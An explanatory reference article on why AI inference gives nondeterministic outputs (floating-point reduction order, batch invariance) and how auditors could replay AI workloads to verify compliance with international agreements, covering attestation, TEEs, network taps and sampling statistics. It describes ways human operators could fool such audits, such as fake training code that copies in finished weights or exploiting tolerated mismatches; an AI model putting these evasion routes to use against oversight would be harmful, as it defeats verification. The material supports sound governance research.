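# Standardised and secured software stacks for reproducible, auditable AI inference and research

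## What an AI software stack is and what it takes to repeat a run

An AI software stack is all the software between a computer chip and an AI application: drivers, mathematical libraries, a compiler, a framework, an inference engine, a scheduler and assorted tools. (Inference means running a trained model.) Many companies and open-source projects release new versions of these layers on their own schedules, and a change in any layer can change a model's output. This is a nuisance for a researcher who wants to repeat an experiment, and a harder problem for a regulator or customer who has to check what a data centre really ran. The proposal to standardise and secure the stack is meant to let an outside party, the auditor, repeat an AI workload and compare the result with the claims of the operator, the party that ran it.

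### One chat request on its way to the chip

| Layer | Task | Examples and suppliers | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Takes the user's text, shows the reply | A chatbot, from the operator | Usually closed |
| Scheduler and inference engine | Group requests and run the model for many users | vLLM, SGLang (open-source projects) | Open |
| Framework | Expresses the model as mathematical operations | PyTorch (begun at Meta) | Open |
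| Compiler | Generates code for the chip | TorchInductor (part of PyTorch), Triton (OpenAI) | Open |
| Mathematical libraries | Supply ready-made, hand-tuned operations | cuBLAS, cuDNN (NVIDIA); rocBLAS, MIOpen (AMD) | NVIDIA's closed, AMD's open |
| Driver | Passes commands and data to the chip | The chip's maker | NVIDIA's partly open |
| Chip | Does the arithmetic | NVIDIA, AMD, Intel | Design closed |

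When a user types a question into a chatbot, the application adds its own instructions and sends the text to the inference engine. *Inside vLLM* (Gordic) describes what happens next in vLLM, a widely used engine. The engine splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words, each with a number) and puts the request in a queue. The engine's scheduler picks the requests that go into the next step. The model runs once for all of them, the engine appends the new tokens to their texts, and the cycle repeats until each reply is finished.

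A request passes through two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt and stores intermediate results for every token in a memory area called the KV cache. In decode, it processes only the newest token, reads the earlier tokens' results from the cache and produces the next token. Decode uses the chip inefficiently, because the chip must load all the model's weights (its learned numbers) to compute a single token. Engines therefore batch requests, loading the weights once and applying them to many users' requests together. Under continuous batching, requests join and leave the batch between steps. vLLM can also split a long prompt into chunks so that it doesn't delay other requests, and it can reuse cached results when two prompts begin with the same text.

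The model is usually a PyTorch program. PyTorch either runs its operations one at a time or compiles it with TorchInductor, which generates new kernels, the small programs that each carry out one operation on the chip. *Hardware-Attributed Operator Profiling for PyTorch* (2026) explains that where a hand-tuned library version of an operation exists, such as cuBLAS for matrix multiplication, the compiler keeps a call to that library instead of generating a kernel. So even in an open framework, much of the heavy arithmetic can run in the chip vendor's own code.

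An auditor cannot read that code on NVIDIA hardware. NVIDIA's *CUBLAS Library* manual describes cuBLAS as linear-algebra routines built on CUDA, the company's programming layer for its chips. These routines are proprietary, and so is cuDNN, the library for neural-network operations. *Verde* (2025), which compares its own operations with cuDNN's, notes that outsiders can neither see all of cuDNN's optimisations nor add their own. In May 2022, NVIDIA opened the part of its driver that runs inside the Linux kernel. But most of the logic that handles CUDA operations is in the part that runs outside the kernel, which remains proprietary, according to *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (2026). That work set out to recover the commands the driver sends to the chip, which the closed code hides.

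AMD publishes its counterparts, rocBLAS and MIOpen. *From the NYU Ultracomputer to Modern Exascale* (2026) notes that PyTorch still calls the device "cuda" when the chip comes from AMD, and that the usual test for whether CUDA is available returns "true". An auditor could not tell who made the chip from a log that recorded only the device name.

### What research and development add

Many more things can vary when a laboratory trains a model than when a chat service runs a finished one. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists training code, training data, settings such as learning rate and batch size, the random numbers drawn, the software tools, the hardware and the resulting weights. When training is spread across many machines, the sequence of random numbers depends on how the work was scheduled as well as on the starting seed. Hatta also points out that publishing the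 weights alone does not let anyone confirm that the stated training procedure produced them.

The stack around training includes the data pipeline, which selects, cleans and orders the training text, and evaluation sandboxes, which are isolated environments where researchers let a model run code or use tools and score what it does. Increasingly, it also includes agents, which are programs in which a model plans, calls tools, receives the results and continues. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes an agent as a loop in which the model receives the agent's state and produces text, the text becomes an action, the action returns an observation, and the observation changes the state for the next round. A database or web page may have changed by the time someone repeats the run, and no setting in the inference engine can correct for that. A faithful replay therefore requires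 a log of the exact context the model received and the result of every tool call. Hydari and Iqbal would also log retries, guardrail decisions and state changes.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most of the numbers in a model in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. With ordinary numbers it makes no difference which addition comes first. With floating-point numbers it does, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives a two-line example:

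(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Here 1e20 is a 1 followed by twenty zeros. In the first line, the computer adds 0.1 to a number so large that the available digits cannot record the change, so the 0.1 is lost before the subtraction. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 is kept. The effect also occurs with much smaller numbers. Thinking Machines Lab repeatedly shuffled and summed a list of eight numbers, the largest of them 1. The exact answer was zero, but over ten thousand sums the computer returned 102 different results.

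A language model adds up long lists of numbers at every layer. The order in which a kernel adds them, called the reduction order, affects the logits, which are the final scores for each candidate token. The differences are usually tiny, but when two candidates have almost equal scores, a change in the last digit can reverse their ranking. In one Thinking Machines Lab test, repeated answers about the physicist Richard Feynman were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which most continued with "Queens, New York" and a few with "New York City".

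From that point on, the model is working from a different text, so every later token can differ too. In a chat, this may change only the wording. Hydari and Iqbal describe an agent writing a database query, where a few tokens determine whether the query selects only "active" customers or "pending" ones as well.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Fixing the random seed is the best-known step towards repeating a run, and the weakest. Most chat systems choose each token at random, weighted by probability. In a toy example from Hydari and Iqbal, a customer-service agent looks up the order with probability 0.637 and escalates the case with probability 0.202. The software draws a number between 0 and 1, and the agent looks up the order if the number is below 0.637 or escalates if it is between 0.637 and 0.839. A fixed seed guarantees the same draw but not the same boundaries. If the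 draw is 0.6369 and a rounding difference moves the first boundary from 0.6370 to 0.6368, the agent escalates even though the seed hasn't changed. Always taking the top-scoring token removes the draw, but rounding differences can still change which token is chosen when the top scores are nearly tied.

A computation is deterministic if repeating it under the same conditions gives identical bits. Those conditions can be narrow. The cuBLAS manual, cited in an old thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*, guarantees identical bits from one version of the toolkit on chips with the same architecture and number of processor cores, but not across versions. With the default settings of Intel's mathematical library, results can differ slightly even from run to run, according to Intel's *Numerical Reproducibility* guide, which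 offers a special mode for users who need identical bits.

Repeating a run also requires batch invariance, which means that a request gets the same bits whatever other requests the engine processes with it. Thinking Machines Lab found that repeating the same matrix multiplication a thousand times gave the same bits every time, but multiplying one row on its own gave a different answer from multiplying that row as part of a large batch. With few rows to work on, a kernel may split a single sum among several processor cores to keep them busy and then combine the partial sums, which changes the reduction order. Ordinary users cannot control how busy the server is, so the same question can get a different answer when there are fewer requests. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, trace the problem to the combination of rounding, changing batches and kernels that adapt to batch size.

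Even batch invariance leaves gaps, because an engine also varies how it chunks a prompt, what it takes from the cache, and whether it computes a position in prefill or in decode. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, therefore define determinism for the whole inference system. Fix the model and the deployment configuration, and take two requests with the same prompt and the same initial state of the random sampler. Write view(r, T) for the sequence of logits and tokens that request r receives during execution T. The system is deterministic if, for any two executions T₁ and T₂,

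view(r₁, T₁) is a prefix of view(r₂, T₂), or the other way round.

The two replies must match bit for bit up to the end of the shorter one, whatever else the server is doing. This is much stricter than requiring repeatability under identical load, and an engine can meet one part of the requirement while failing another. In tests, one SGLang configuration matched on every batch comparison but on only 3 of 384 comparisons between prefill and decode.

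Getting identical results on different hardware is a separate problem. NVIDIA warns that the same routine with the same inputs may give different bits on a different chip architecture. For sums, NVIDIA says the "GPU-to-GPU" setting in its CUB library sorts the numbers by size into a fixed number of groups, three by default, so that the structure of the addition no longer depends on the chip. The setting covers only this type of operation on NVIDIA's products, so it can't ensure that a whole model gives identical results on any vendor's chip.

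Bit-exact replay means repeating a recorded computation and getting the same result, bit for bit. It needs a deterministic computation and a sufficiently detailed record, and more of one reduces the need for the other. If the engine is not batch-invariant, the operator has to log at least the size and shape of every batch the request passed through, and the auditor has to recreate those batches. If the engine meets Qin and colleagues' definition, the auditor can run the request alone.

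### Repeating a result and auditing it

A replay test shows only that the recorded inputs lead to the recorded output, so an operator could pass it and still deceive the auditor. The operator might answer customers with a cheap model and give the auditor a repeatable record from an expensive one, or run a forbidden training job without logging it. The auditor also needs to know that the record is true (it describes the computation that took place) and complete (no computation is missing). Repeatability doesn't guarantee that an output is right, either. Qin and colleagues stress that a system can satisfy their definition and still depart from what the model should compute.

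Four tools help with the first of these needs, though each is limited. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the file. An operator that publishes the hash of an output cannot later replace that output undetected. A digital signature ties a statement to the holder of a secret key, so an operator that signs a statement cannot later disown it. Neither tool stops the operator from hashing and signing something false.

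Attestation goes further because the hardware produces the signature. At start-up, the machine computes a hash of the software it loads, and a key built into the chip signs the hash. The auditor compares this hash with that of the expected software. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area that isolates a computation from the rest of the machine and from the owner's administrators, and can attest to what it loaded. Both attestation and TEEs require trust in the chip's maker. Attestation covers only the machines that produce it, so it does not reveal an undeclared cluster.

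In *EigenAI* (2026), Alves, Stephens and colleagues describe how their own company's service combines these pieces. A request names the hash of the software package, the chip architecture, the driver version, the sampling settings and the random seed. The operator runs it, signs a receipt containing hashes of the request and the output, and publishes the receipt with an encrypted copy of both. Anyone who doubts the result can demand a rerun. Checkers then repeat the request inside TEEs, which obtain the decryption key only after attesting that they are running the approved software, and compare the new output with the original byte by byte. This is a strong check on published results, but it does not cover computations that the operator never published.

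### Three meanings of "standardised"

Proposals for a standardised stack can ask for three quite different things. The division is this reference's own.

The first is an approved image, a fixed, signed set of software that all parties agree to run. The auditor can then look for one known hash. Vendors would have to let others freeze and redistribute their libraries, keep old versions available and agree on who approves a security fix. For the open layers, the auditor can also check that the image matches its source code, using what Hatta calls reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical program. Only the vendor can run that check on closed libraries. A single image for all chips also looks unrealistic at present. *Meganeura* (2026), which used PyTorch for comparison on NVIDIA, AMD and Intel machines, needed a different package source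 for each vendor and ended up with versions ranging from 2.10 to 2.13. One image per vendor is more plausible. Each security fix would still produce a new image and, given the cuBLAS rule about versions, might change the output bits.

A numerical specification would instead be a published rule for how each operation must round and in what order it must add. Vendors could keep their code secret as long as the results matched, but they would lose some freedom to choose the fastest order for each chip, and someone would need to test their products for conformity. The rule would also have to cover the hardware. Thinking Machines Lab notes that the matrix instructions inside a chip may each add in a different internal order, which no library can change. *Verde* describes a small-scale precedent, RepOps, a library of reproducible operations that its developers benchmarked on four NVIDIA GPUs. RepOps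 supports only 32-bit numbers, which its developers chose because chips follow the common arithmetic standard most widely in that format, but large models mostly run in shorter formats.

The least intrusive version is a common run record, in which operators would keep whatever software they liked and log it, together with the inputs, in a form any auditor could read. Hatta asks for roughly this for training, with a machine-readable list of every input, including the toolchain and hardware. Vendors would need to make each layer report its exact version and settings, including which kernels it selected, and to keep old software and chips available to auditors. It is hard to know when the list is complete. Alves and colleagues found unexplained differences during testing that turned out to come from faulty memory, and they now require operators to switch on error correction, a setting few people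 designing a log format would have thought to include.

EigenAI combines an approved software package with a signed run record, but it has no numerical specification that holds across chips. Its operators and checkers must therefore use the same GPU architecture. When Alves and colleagues compared NVIDIA's A100 with its successor, the H100, none of the outputs matched bit for bit.

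## Policy analyses and expert interviews on why auditors need repeatable workloads

The case for repeatable AI workloads comes mostly from researchers who study how rival governments could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that a state may refuse to limit its AI development if it cannot confirm that others are doing the same, since one-sided restraint would put it at a disadvantage. The study, a working paper from the American policy research organisation RAND, has not been formally peer reviewed. It covers projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months and assumes that governments may be determined to hide violations.

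### From a rule to a rerun

A government might require developers to test models for dangerous abilities before release, limit the computing power that goes into training, or restrict models built for military purposes. For all of these, Baker and colleagues point out, the auditor faces much the same problem, which is to find out what models, data and code the operator used. They divide the work into four tasks, adapting a scheme from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks whether a country's nuclear declarations are correct and complete. The auditor has to confirm that:

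- declared models and outputs came about in the way the operator claims
- declared models, data and code have the properties the rule requires
- known data centres did no large-scale work that the operator left undeclared
- there are no hidden data centres or large hidden collections of chips.

Auditors can rerun computations to check claims about how a model or an output was produced. During training, developers save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model's weights. The auditor picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random, runs the declared code on the declared data from the earlier one, and checks whether the result matches the later one. For inference, the auditor reruns a random sample of prompts. All the proposals rely on samples because rerunning everything would double the computation.

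A successful rerun does not by itself prove that the declared training took place. Baker and colleagues, who build on earlier research by Choi and others, want the auditor to establish that the declared workload really produces the claimed result (they call this faithfulness) and that there is no practical way to come up with such a declaration except by doing the work (uniqueness). An operator could write "training" code that overwrites the weights with finished values hidden in the training data. That code would rerun perfectly, even though no training took place. Baker and colleagues list more than a dozen extra constraints that might rule out such tricks, such as verifiably random starting weights and data order, but they say it is unclear which constraints would be enough.

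Auditors need repeatable workloads so that they can interpret a failed rerun. Cankaya notes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that a mismatch does not show its cause, which could be cheating, a bit flipped by a cosmic ray or a mistake in the auditor's software. If honest operators often produce mismatches, a dishonest one can blame the same causes. Treating every mismatch as a violation would lead to false accusations that soon end the agreement. The auditor therefore needs to know every layer of the stack that can change the result, and those layers must behave the same way in the rerun.

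Baker and colleagues think this is achievable for inference. They identify six obstacles to exact repetition, apart from fixing the model and its inputs, and offer a remedy for each:

| Obstacle | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| The software draws random numbers on purpose | Record the seeds and share them with the auditor |
| Some models route a request to different sub-networks depending on the rest of the batch | Repeat whole batches |
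| Rounding depends on the order of addition | Convert the model to integers, whose sums are exact |
| Numbers that exceed the available range are handled in an order-dependent way | Let them wrap around, as on an odometer |
| The two sides round differently, for example after a division | Agree on one rounding procedure |
| The hardware makes an error | Redo the computation and use error-correcting memory |

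They call these methods "relatively straightforward", but they base this on reading and reasoning and did not run a model this way. The remedy for rounding would also be a substantial burden on operators, who would have to serve an integer version of each model. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that converting a model brings no speed advantage on NVIDIA's H100 if the developer already trained it in an 8-bit floating-point format. They also describe hardware errors as very rare, citing studies that found at most about thirty memory errors per billion hours of operation, but Alves and colleagues found faulty memory while testing a single service.

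The weakest part of the argument is the claim that checking a computation means repeating it. Three of the six verification methods that Baker and colleagues describe rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. These need no reruns and little new technology, although it is unclear how well they would work against a government with loyal employees. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a physical alternative for one rule, a ban on large training runs. Without seeing any code, inspectors could limit each group of, say, 128 chips to a slow outside connection, which would carry text for chatbot users but not the far larger volumes of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Scher and Thiergart also think that physical inspections can often replace technology that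 doesn't exist yet.

A government that only wants to prevent large training runs may not need replay. Replay is much harder to avoid when the rule concerns what a particular model did or how its developer trained it, and when the operator will not let the auditor read its code and data.

### Whose software the auditor must trust

The proposals differ widely in what they ask of the software stack, and only some of them would require a standard one.

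| Proposal | What the operator must do | What the auditor must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips (Baker and colleagues) | Run system software that the auditor can verify; declare models and data in a set format | Hardware, firmware and system software in the operator's own machines |
| Devices that tap traffic between chips (Baker and colleagues) | Declare the code it ran | The taps and the computers that analyse their data |
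| Power meters and partial reruns (Baker and colleagues) | Supply programs that the auditor can rerun | The meters and the auditor's replay computers |
| Reruns in a shared data centre (Scher and Thiergart) | Declare its workloads | A data centre that every party considers secure |
| Model tests inside a TEE (Scher and Thiergart) | Run only code that both sides approved | The TEE and its manufacturer |

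Baker and colleagues note, in a footnote to their appendix on securing the full stack, that the auditor's software has to be correct but the operator's application software does not. If the operator's chatbot has a bug, the auditor can rerun the same program and get the same bug. A standard therefore need not require both sides to approve the application software, which is a large and fast-changing part of the stack.

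The auditor still has to examine the operator's code, because it might disguise what it does, like the training program that copies in finished weights. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring training code to have a recognisable structure, with separate functions for running the model, calculating the adjustment to the weights and applying it. Operators might then have to submit two versions of a program, one arranged for inspection and another that runs at the original speed. The auditor would check that their outputs were sufficiently similar. The two versions may well add numbers in different orders, so this safeguard is hard to reconcile with a requirement that outputs match bit for bit.

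What an auditor must verify below the application depends on who owns the machine. If checks run on the operator's chips, the auditor needs assurance about the operating system, the firmware (the low-level software built into the hardware) and the chip itself. Baker and colleagues set out four steps for each layer: someone discloses the design, and the auditor confirms that the disclosed design is the real one, tests it for weaknesses and gets them fixed. They warn that this may be slow and expensive, and may require companies to reveal valuable designs. If the auditor owns the replay computers, it can buy them from suppliers it trusts and compare results from several of them.

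The size of the software matters too. Linux contains millions of lines of code, and researchers found more than a thousand security flaws in it within a few years. A hypervisor, the program that separates virtual machines on the same computer, can have only tens of thousands. One security expert told Baker and colleagues that a hypervisor such as KVM would be suitable even for high-stakes uses, at least after extensive auditing. An operating system built only for verification could also leave out graphics, many drivers and much else. This favours a small approved image underneath the AI software, with the operator free to change most of what runs on top.

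Attestation would confirm that the machine loaded this image, but the auditor needs a reference hash to compare with. Normally the manufacturer publishes one. When the auditor and operator represent rival states, the manufacturer may be on the operator's side, so Baker and colleagues suggest that the two parties produce the reference together by emulating a correct start-up. They also note that firmware attests to itself, so malicious firmware might hide its own changes. Some of the start-up code is fixed in the chip at the factory, so later updates cannot repair flaws in it.

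Scher and Thiergart's model tests would use a more strictly approved image, because the TEE would run only code that both sides had accepted. They expected minimal versions of this to become available soon, but doubted that existing chips could resist a well-resourced state. They called a computing facility that all parties trust "a tall order" and judged that the vast majority of the mechanisms they reviewed would need years of research and development.

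Another approach focuses on network traffic rather than software. Harack and colleagues proposed "digital perimeters" in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), which builds its own design on the idea, describes these perimeters as committing the operator to a fixed record of a whole computing cluster's traffic. The operator can then run any software inside the perimeter, as long as it can later account for what came out.

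### Recording first and checking later

Cankaya's working draft turns this idea into a complete system. It is a reference architecture, meaning a plan that shows which parts a system needs and how they fit together. Its author presents it as a set of assertions for specialists to correct. The process runs as follows:

1. Network taps copy the traffic that passes between a group of AI servers and the outside world. They hash it in chunks without interpreting it.
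2. The hashes travel over an optical fibre that splits in two, so the operator and the auditor receive the same signal. The operator recomputes the hashes to make sure that the taps are not leaking anything else.
3. The operator keeps the original traffic, or a means of reproducing it, and writes a manifest that states which hashes belong to which piece of work.
4. Later, the auditor picks some of the hashes at random. The operator has to feed the matching data into a group of isolated computers inside its own facility, along with the details needed to repeat the work.
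5. These computers check the data against the hashes, rerun the computation and screen the result for violations. There are at least three sets of them. The operator trusts one, the auditor trusts another and a third party trusts the last.
6. If all the sets agree, they release a verdict that contains as little information as possible.

An operator that cannot produce the data behind a hash fails outright. If the data match the hash but the rerun gives a different output, the parties investigate, because the cause may be a false declaration or a technical fault. Cankaya does not specify how they would do this.

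Cankaya doubts that rival governments would trust commercial TEEs, because a manufacturer might be unable to withstand a foreign government, let alone its own. The design therefore avoids any digital component that both sides have to trust. It can even use untrusted AI chips for the reruns, because a small, simple computer gives each chip the inputs but withholds the output that the operator claimed. A compromised chip can't copy that output, so it can pass only by doing the calculation correctly.

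The system requires the operator to keep a run record for its AI software. The record must include the chip model, the exact weights in the format deployed, how the model was divided among chips, the software versions and any custom kernels, and the batch size at every step. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment. The operator must also avoid operations whose result depends on which processor finishes first. Cankaya argues that with this information the auditor can reproduce the original arithmetic, even on different hardware, by emulating the order of addition.

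The list is short, but its entry for software versions covers a lot. Knowing which cuBLAS release the operator used does not help an auditor who has no copy of it or cannot inspect how it adds. The auditor needs either the vendor's closed code inside the isolated environment or an accurate emulator of it.

Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. These figures are a guess at what governments and companies would accept, and nobody has yet built the system and totalled its cost. Installation should take weeks or months, so the design favours parts already on the market.

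Cankaya and colleagues worked out a more detailed design of the tap for the point where a whole data centre connects to the outside world. They expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration device. So far they have a design and a Python simulation, which handled about 39 megabits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,500 times as much, but they cite other researchers who built a comparable traffic-cleaning device for links of that speed. Repeatability also matters to this design because, if the auditor tolerates small differences between an output and its rerun, the operator can use them to smuggle information out.

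### How many reruns are enough

The architecture doesn't have to catch every violation, because it assumes a covert adversary, an operator that cheats only if it expects to get away with it. Cankaya takes this model from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Write q for the probability that the auditor detects the cheating, C for what detection would cost the operator and G for what the operator expects to gain. Cheating does not pay if

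q × C > G.

Random sampling determines q. Suppose that a fraction p of an operator's records are false. If the auditor picks one record at random, the probability that it is true is 1 − p. If the auditor picks k records independently, the probability that all of them are true is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The auditor finds at least one false record in all other cases, so

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

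Cankaya and colleagues give the example of an operator that falsifies 0.1% of its records and an auditor that makes 3,200 checks. Then (1 − 0.001)^3,200 is about 0.04, and P is about 0.96. The total number of records does not appear in the formula. The same 3,200 checks work as well for ten billion records as for ten million, and this is what makes auditing a large data centre affordable. The working draft gives further values:

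| Checks | Chance of detection if 1% of records are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95.0% |

To detect violations with 95% confidence, an auditor needs roughly 3 divided by p checks, where p is the fraction of requests that are forbidden, so small violations take many checks to find. If an operator handles a billion requests a day, 0.1% of them is a million requests. An operator that needed only a thousand forbidden requests would have p equal to one in a million, and 3,200 checks would have about a 0.3% chance of catching it. Baker and colleagues limit their study to large-scale computing partly for this reason, though they note that small deployments of a powerful model could be dangerous too.

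The formula also rests on three assumptions, which an operator would try to break.

**The sample must be random.** The operator must not be able to predict or influence which records the auditor will pick. Hashing everything first helps, because the operator commits to its records before it learns which ones the auditor wants. However, some violations are so concentrated that a random sample will probably miss them. For example, an operator could splice together the records of two training runs, leaving a false step only at the join. Baker and colleagues would counter this by running a test that needs little compute on every segment, instead of a compute-intensive rerun of a few.

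**The records must be complete.** The fraction p covers only what the operator recorded. If the operator runs a forbidden job on unmonitored machines and logs everything else honestly, p is zero and no number of checks will find the job. Complete records must also include what users typed. Baker and colleagues estimate that storage would add only about 0.01% to the cost of processing the data, but privacy is a bigger obstacle, since some AI companies let customers choose to have nothing retained. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping data for only a few days, or letting the auditor choose a sample from hashes so that the operator has to store only that sample.

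**A rerun must expose every false record it checks.** If it exposes only half of them, the auditor has to replace p with p/2, and the probability in the example falls from 0.96 to 0.80.

An honest operator needs the opposite guarantee, that a true record never fails a check. Suppose that an operator never cheats, but one rerun in a thousand fails to match because of some unexplained difference in the software. By the same formula, an auditor who runs 3,200 checks will see at least one mismatch with a probability of 0.96, and should expect about three. The audit would be almost as likely to raise an alarm about this operator as about one that falsifies 0.1% of its records.

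Excuses weaken deterrence. With q at 0.96, a penalty slightly larger than the gain is enough to deter. If the operator can pass off three out of four detected violations as technical faults, the effective q drops to 0.24, and the penalty has to be more than four times the gain. Nobody has measured C or G for rival governments, and a state that believed AI would give it a decisive advantage might accept a very large penalty.

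### Customers, scientists and regulators

Most people who might want to repeat an AI workload face a less capable opponent than a hostile government. For example, a customer who pays for a large model may want to know that the provider isn't secretly using a smaller one. Baker and colleagues observe that to check this kind of rule, an auditor only has to confirm that the outputs came from the declared model. The auditor doesn't need to search for hidden data centres, because secret computation elsewhere doesn't affect what the customer received. Customers could send test questions themselves, but a dishonest provider might recognise the tests from their wording or the sender's internet address. Choosing tests at random from requests the provider has already answered and hashed avoids this problem.

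Scientists usually want others to be able to repeat their experiments. A run record like the one Hatta proposes for training would meet much of that need without network taps or guarded rooms. Researchers may also be satisfied if a second run supports the same conclusion, whereas an auditor who suspects fraud has more reason to insist that it reproduce the same bits.

Replay helps auditors check compliance with some regulations more than others. Cankaya and colleagues note that several jurisdictions, including China and the European Union, already have binding rules on how companies may use generative AI, what they must disclose or how they must test it. An auditor can check compliance with many such rules without a rerun. If a company has to test a model before release, for example, the main question is whether customers get the model that was tested. Scher and Thiergart would answer this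 by comparing hashes to show that the code and weights inside the TEE are the same during the test as in deployment. Replay is more useful when a rule covers everyday operation, such as a duty to filter dangerous requests. The auditor would then want to rerun past requests and check whether the declared system, including its filter, gives the recorded answers.

Other industries already have to keep detailed technical records. Cankaya cites the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse, which used 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic in Frankfurt when EU financial rules required timestamped evidence. A US government memorandum required federal civilian agencies at its highest logging level to keep complete copies of their network traffic for 72 hours. In May 2026, the government replaced it with a memorandum that sets priorities according to risk. These examples show that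 capturing traffic on a large scale is ordinary engineering, but they set no such precedent for rerunning the computations behind the traffic.

### How far expert judgement can go

Baker and colleagues conducted 18 semi-structured interviews with specialists in computer security, hardware, machine learning, AI policy and international relations, asking them to point out errors and omissions in the findings or to answer narrower technical questions. Such interviews are a sensible way to improve an analysis, but they cannot show what share of experts consider replay necessary or believe that the proposed remedies would work.

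Several of the computer security specialists also remarked that the scenario differed from the ones they normally study. A security engineer can usually trust at least one party, whether the chip designer, the cloud provider or the user who wrote the code, but in this scenario all of them might be working together against the auditor.

The main analyses are also not independent of one another. Scher and Thiergart drew on Baker's work before it was published, Baker and colleagues thank Scher, Thiergart, Harack and Cankaya for feedback, and Cankaya thanks Scher and Baker. The analyses' agreement on the value of partial reruns is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

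Careful reasoning can find flaws in a design. Once someone has described training code that copies in finished weights, every later proposal has to address it, whether or not anyone has tried it. Reasoning is much less reliable at showing that no flaws remain, and Baker and colleagues themselves expect that operators will be able to get around the technical methods until research has advanced substantially. Their list of six obstacles to exact repetition can be tested more directly, since anyone with a model and a few chips can apply the remedies, repeat a prompt and count the differences.

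## Experiments on why the same prompt gives different outputs

Temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses each token. At temperature zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score, a method known as greedy decoding, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab tested this by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The lab got 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one came up 78 times.

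The answers first diverged on Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Most of the 80 versions therefore came from later splits among those 992. When the lab switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

That result alone doesn't prove that batch size was the cause, because the new kernels would also have removed any other variation in the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab also relied on its tests of single matrix multiplications, in which repeating a multiplication always gave the same result but changing the batch size gave a different one. In one test, the two versions of the same row differed by up to 1,669, in sums whose individual terms were as large as a million.

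Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, tested the effect of batching on a whole model, the very small Qwen2.5-0.5B. They ran fixed texts through it twice alone, as a control, and then in a batch of 32. Across 32,640 token positions, the two solo runs always agreed on the top token. Batching changed it at 62 positions, or 0.19%.

A larger batch does not always change an output more than a smaller one. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared one answer from Qwen3-8B across five batches in vLLM. The answer diverged from the solo answer at token 58 in a batch of eight copies of the prompt, but matched it throughout with 32 copies, with 128 copies, and among 128 mixed prompts. A single example cannot show how often this happens, but it fits the idea that an answer changes only when the batch size leads a kernel to add numbers in a different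 order.

### How splitting a sum can change a word

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. The model is choosing between "Queens" and "New", and "New" has a score of 10.1. The score of "Queens" is the sum of one 10.0 and seven 0.04s.

On a busy server, each core has plenty of complete sums to work on, so one core adds all eight numbers from left to right. It gets 10.0 + 0.04 = 10.04, which it rounds to 10.0. It rounds away each remaining 0.04 in the same way, so the total stays at 10.0 and the model writes "New".

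On a quiet server, some cores would be idle, so the kernel splits the sum in two:

10.0 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 10.0

0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.16

10.0 + 0.16 = 10.16, which rounds to 10.2

Now "Queens" beats "New" by 10.2 to 10.1. (The exact sum is 10.28, so the split version is closer, though neither is exact.) The calculation is deterministic. The same split will always give 10.2, and an auditor who knows how the kernel divided the sum can reproduce it.

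*God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) gives an example from kernel code in which the batch size determines how many pieces each sum is split into. Gond and colleagues list four places where a model adds up long lists of numbers: matrix multiplication, attention (which relates each token to earlier ones), normalisation (which rescales values between steps) and the exchange of partial results between chips. A small change in any of these sums can pass through the remaining layers to the final scores.

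Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that about half of the gaps between the two top scores did not change in 16-bit formats, because the numerical error was so small that rounding removed it.

### Atomic additions and the older explanation

Before the Feynman experiment, many people blamed the chip's parallel threads for the differing outputs, because the threads may finish in a different order each time. Thinking Machines Lab quotes a sentence to this effect from a recent preprint. The same sentence appears in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed study of how the problem affects test scores.

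The order in which cores finish can affect the result only if the kernel uses atomic addition. In such a kernel, several cores add their partial sums to the same total. If two cores read the total at the same moment and each wrote back its own new value, one contribution would be lost. Atomic addition prevents this by making each core's read, add and write a single step that no other core can interrupt. This guarantees that every partial sum is added, but does not fix the order in which they are added.

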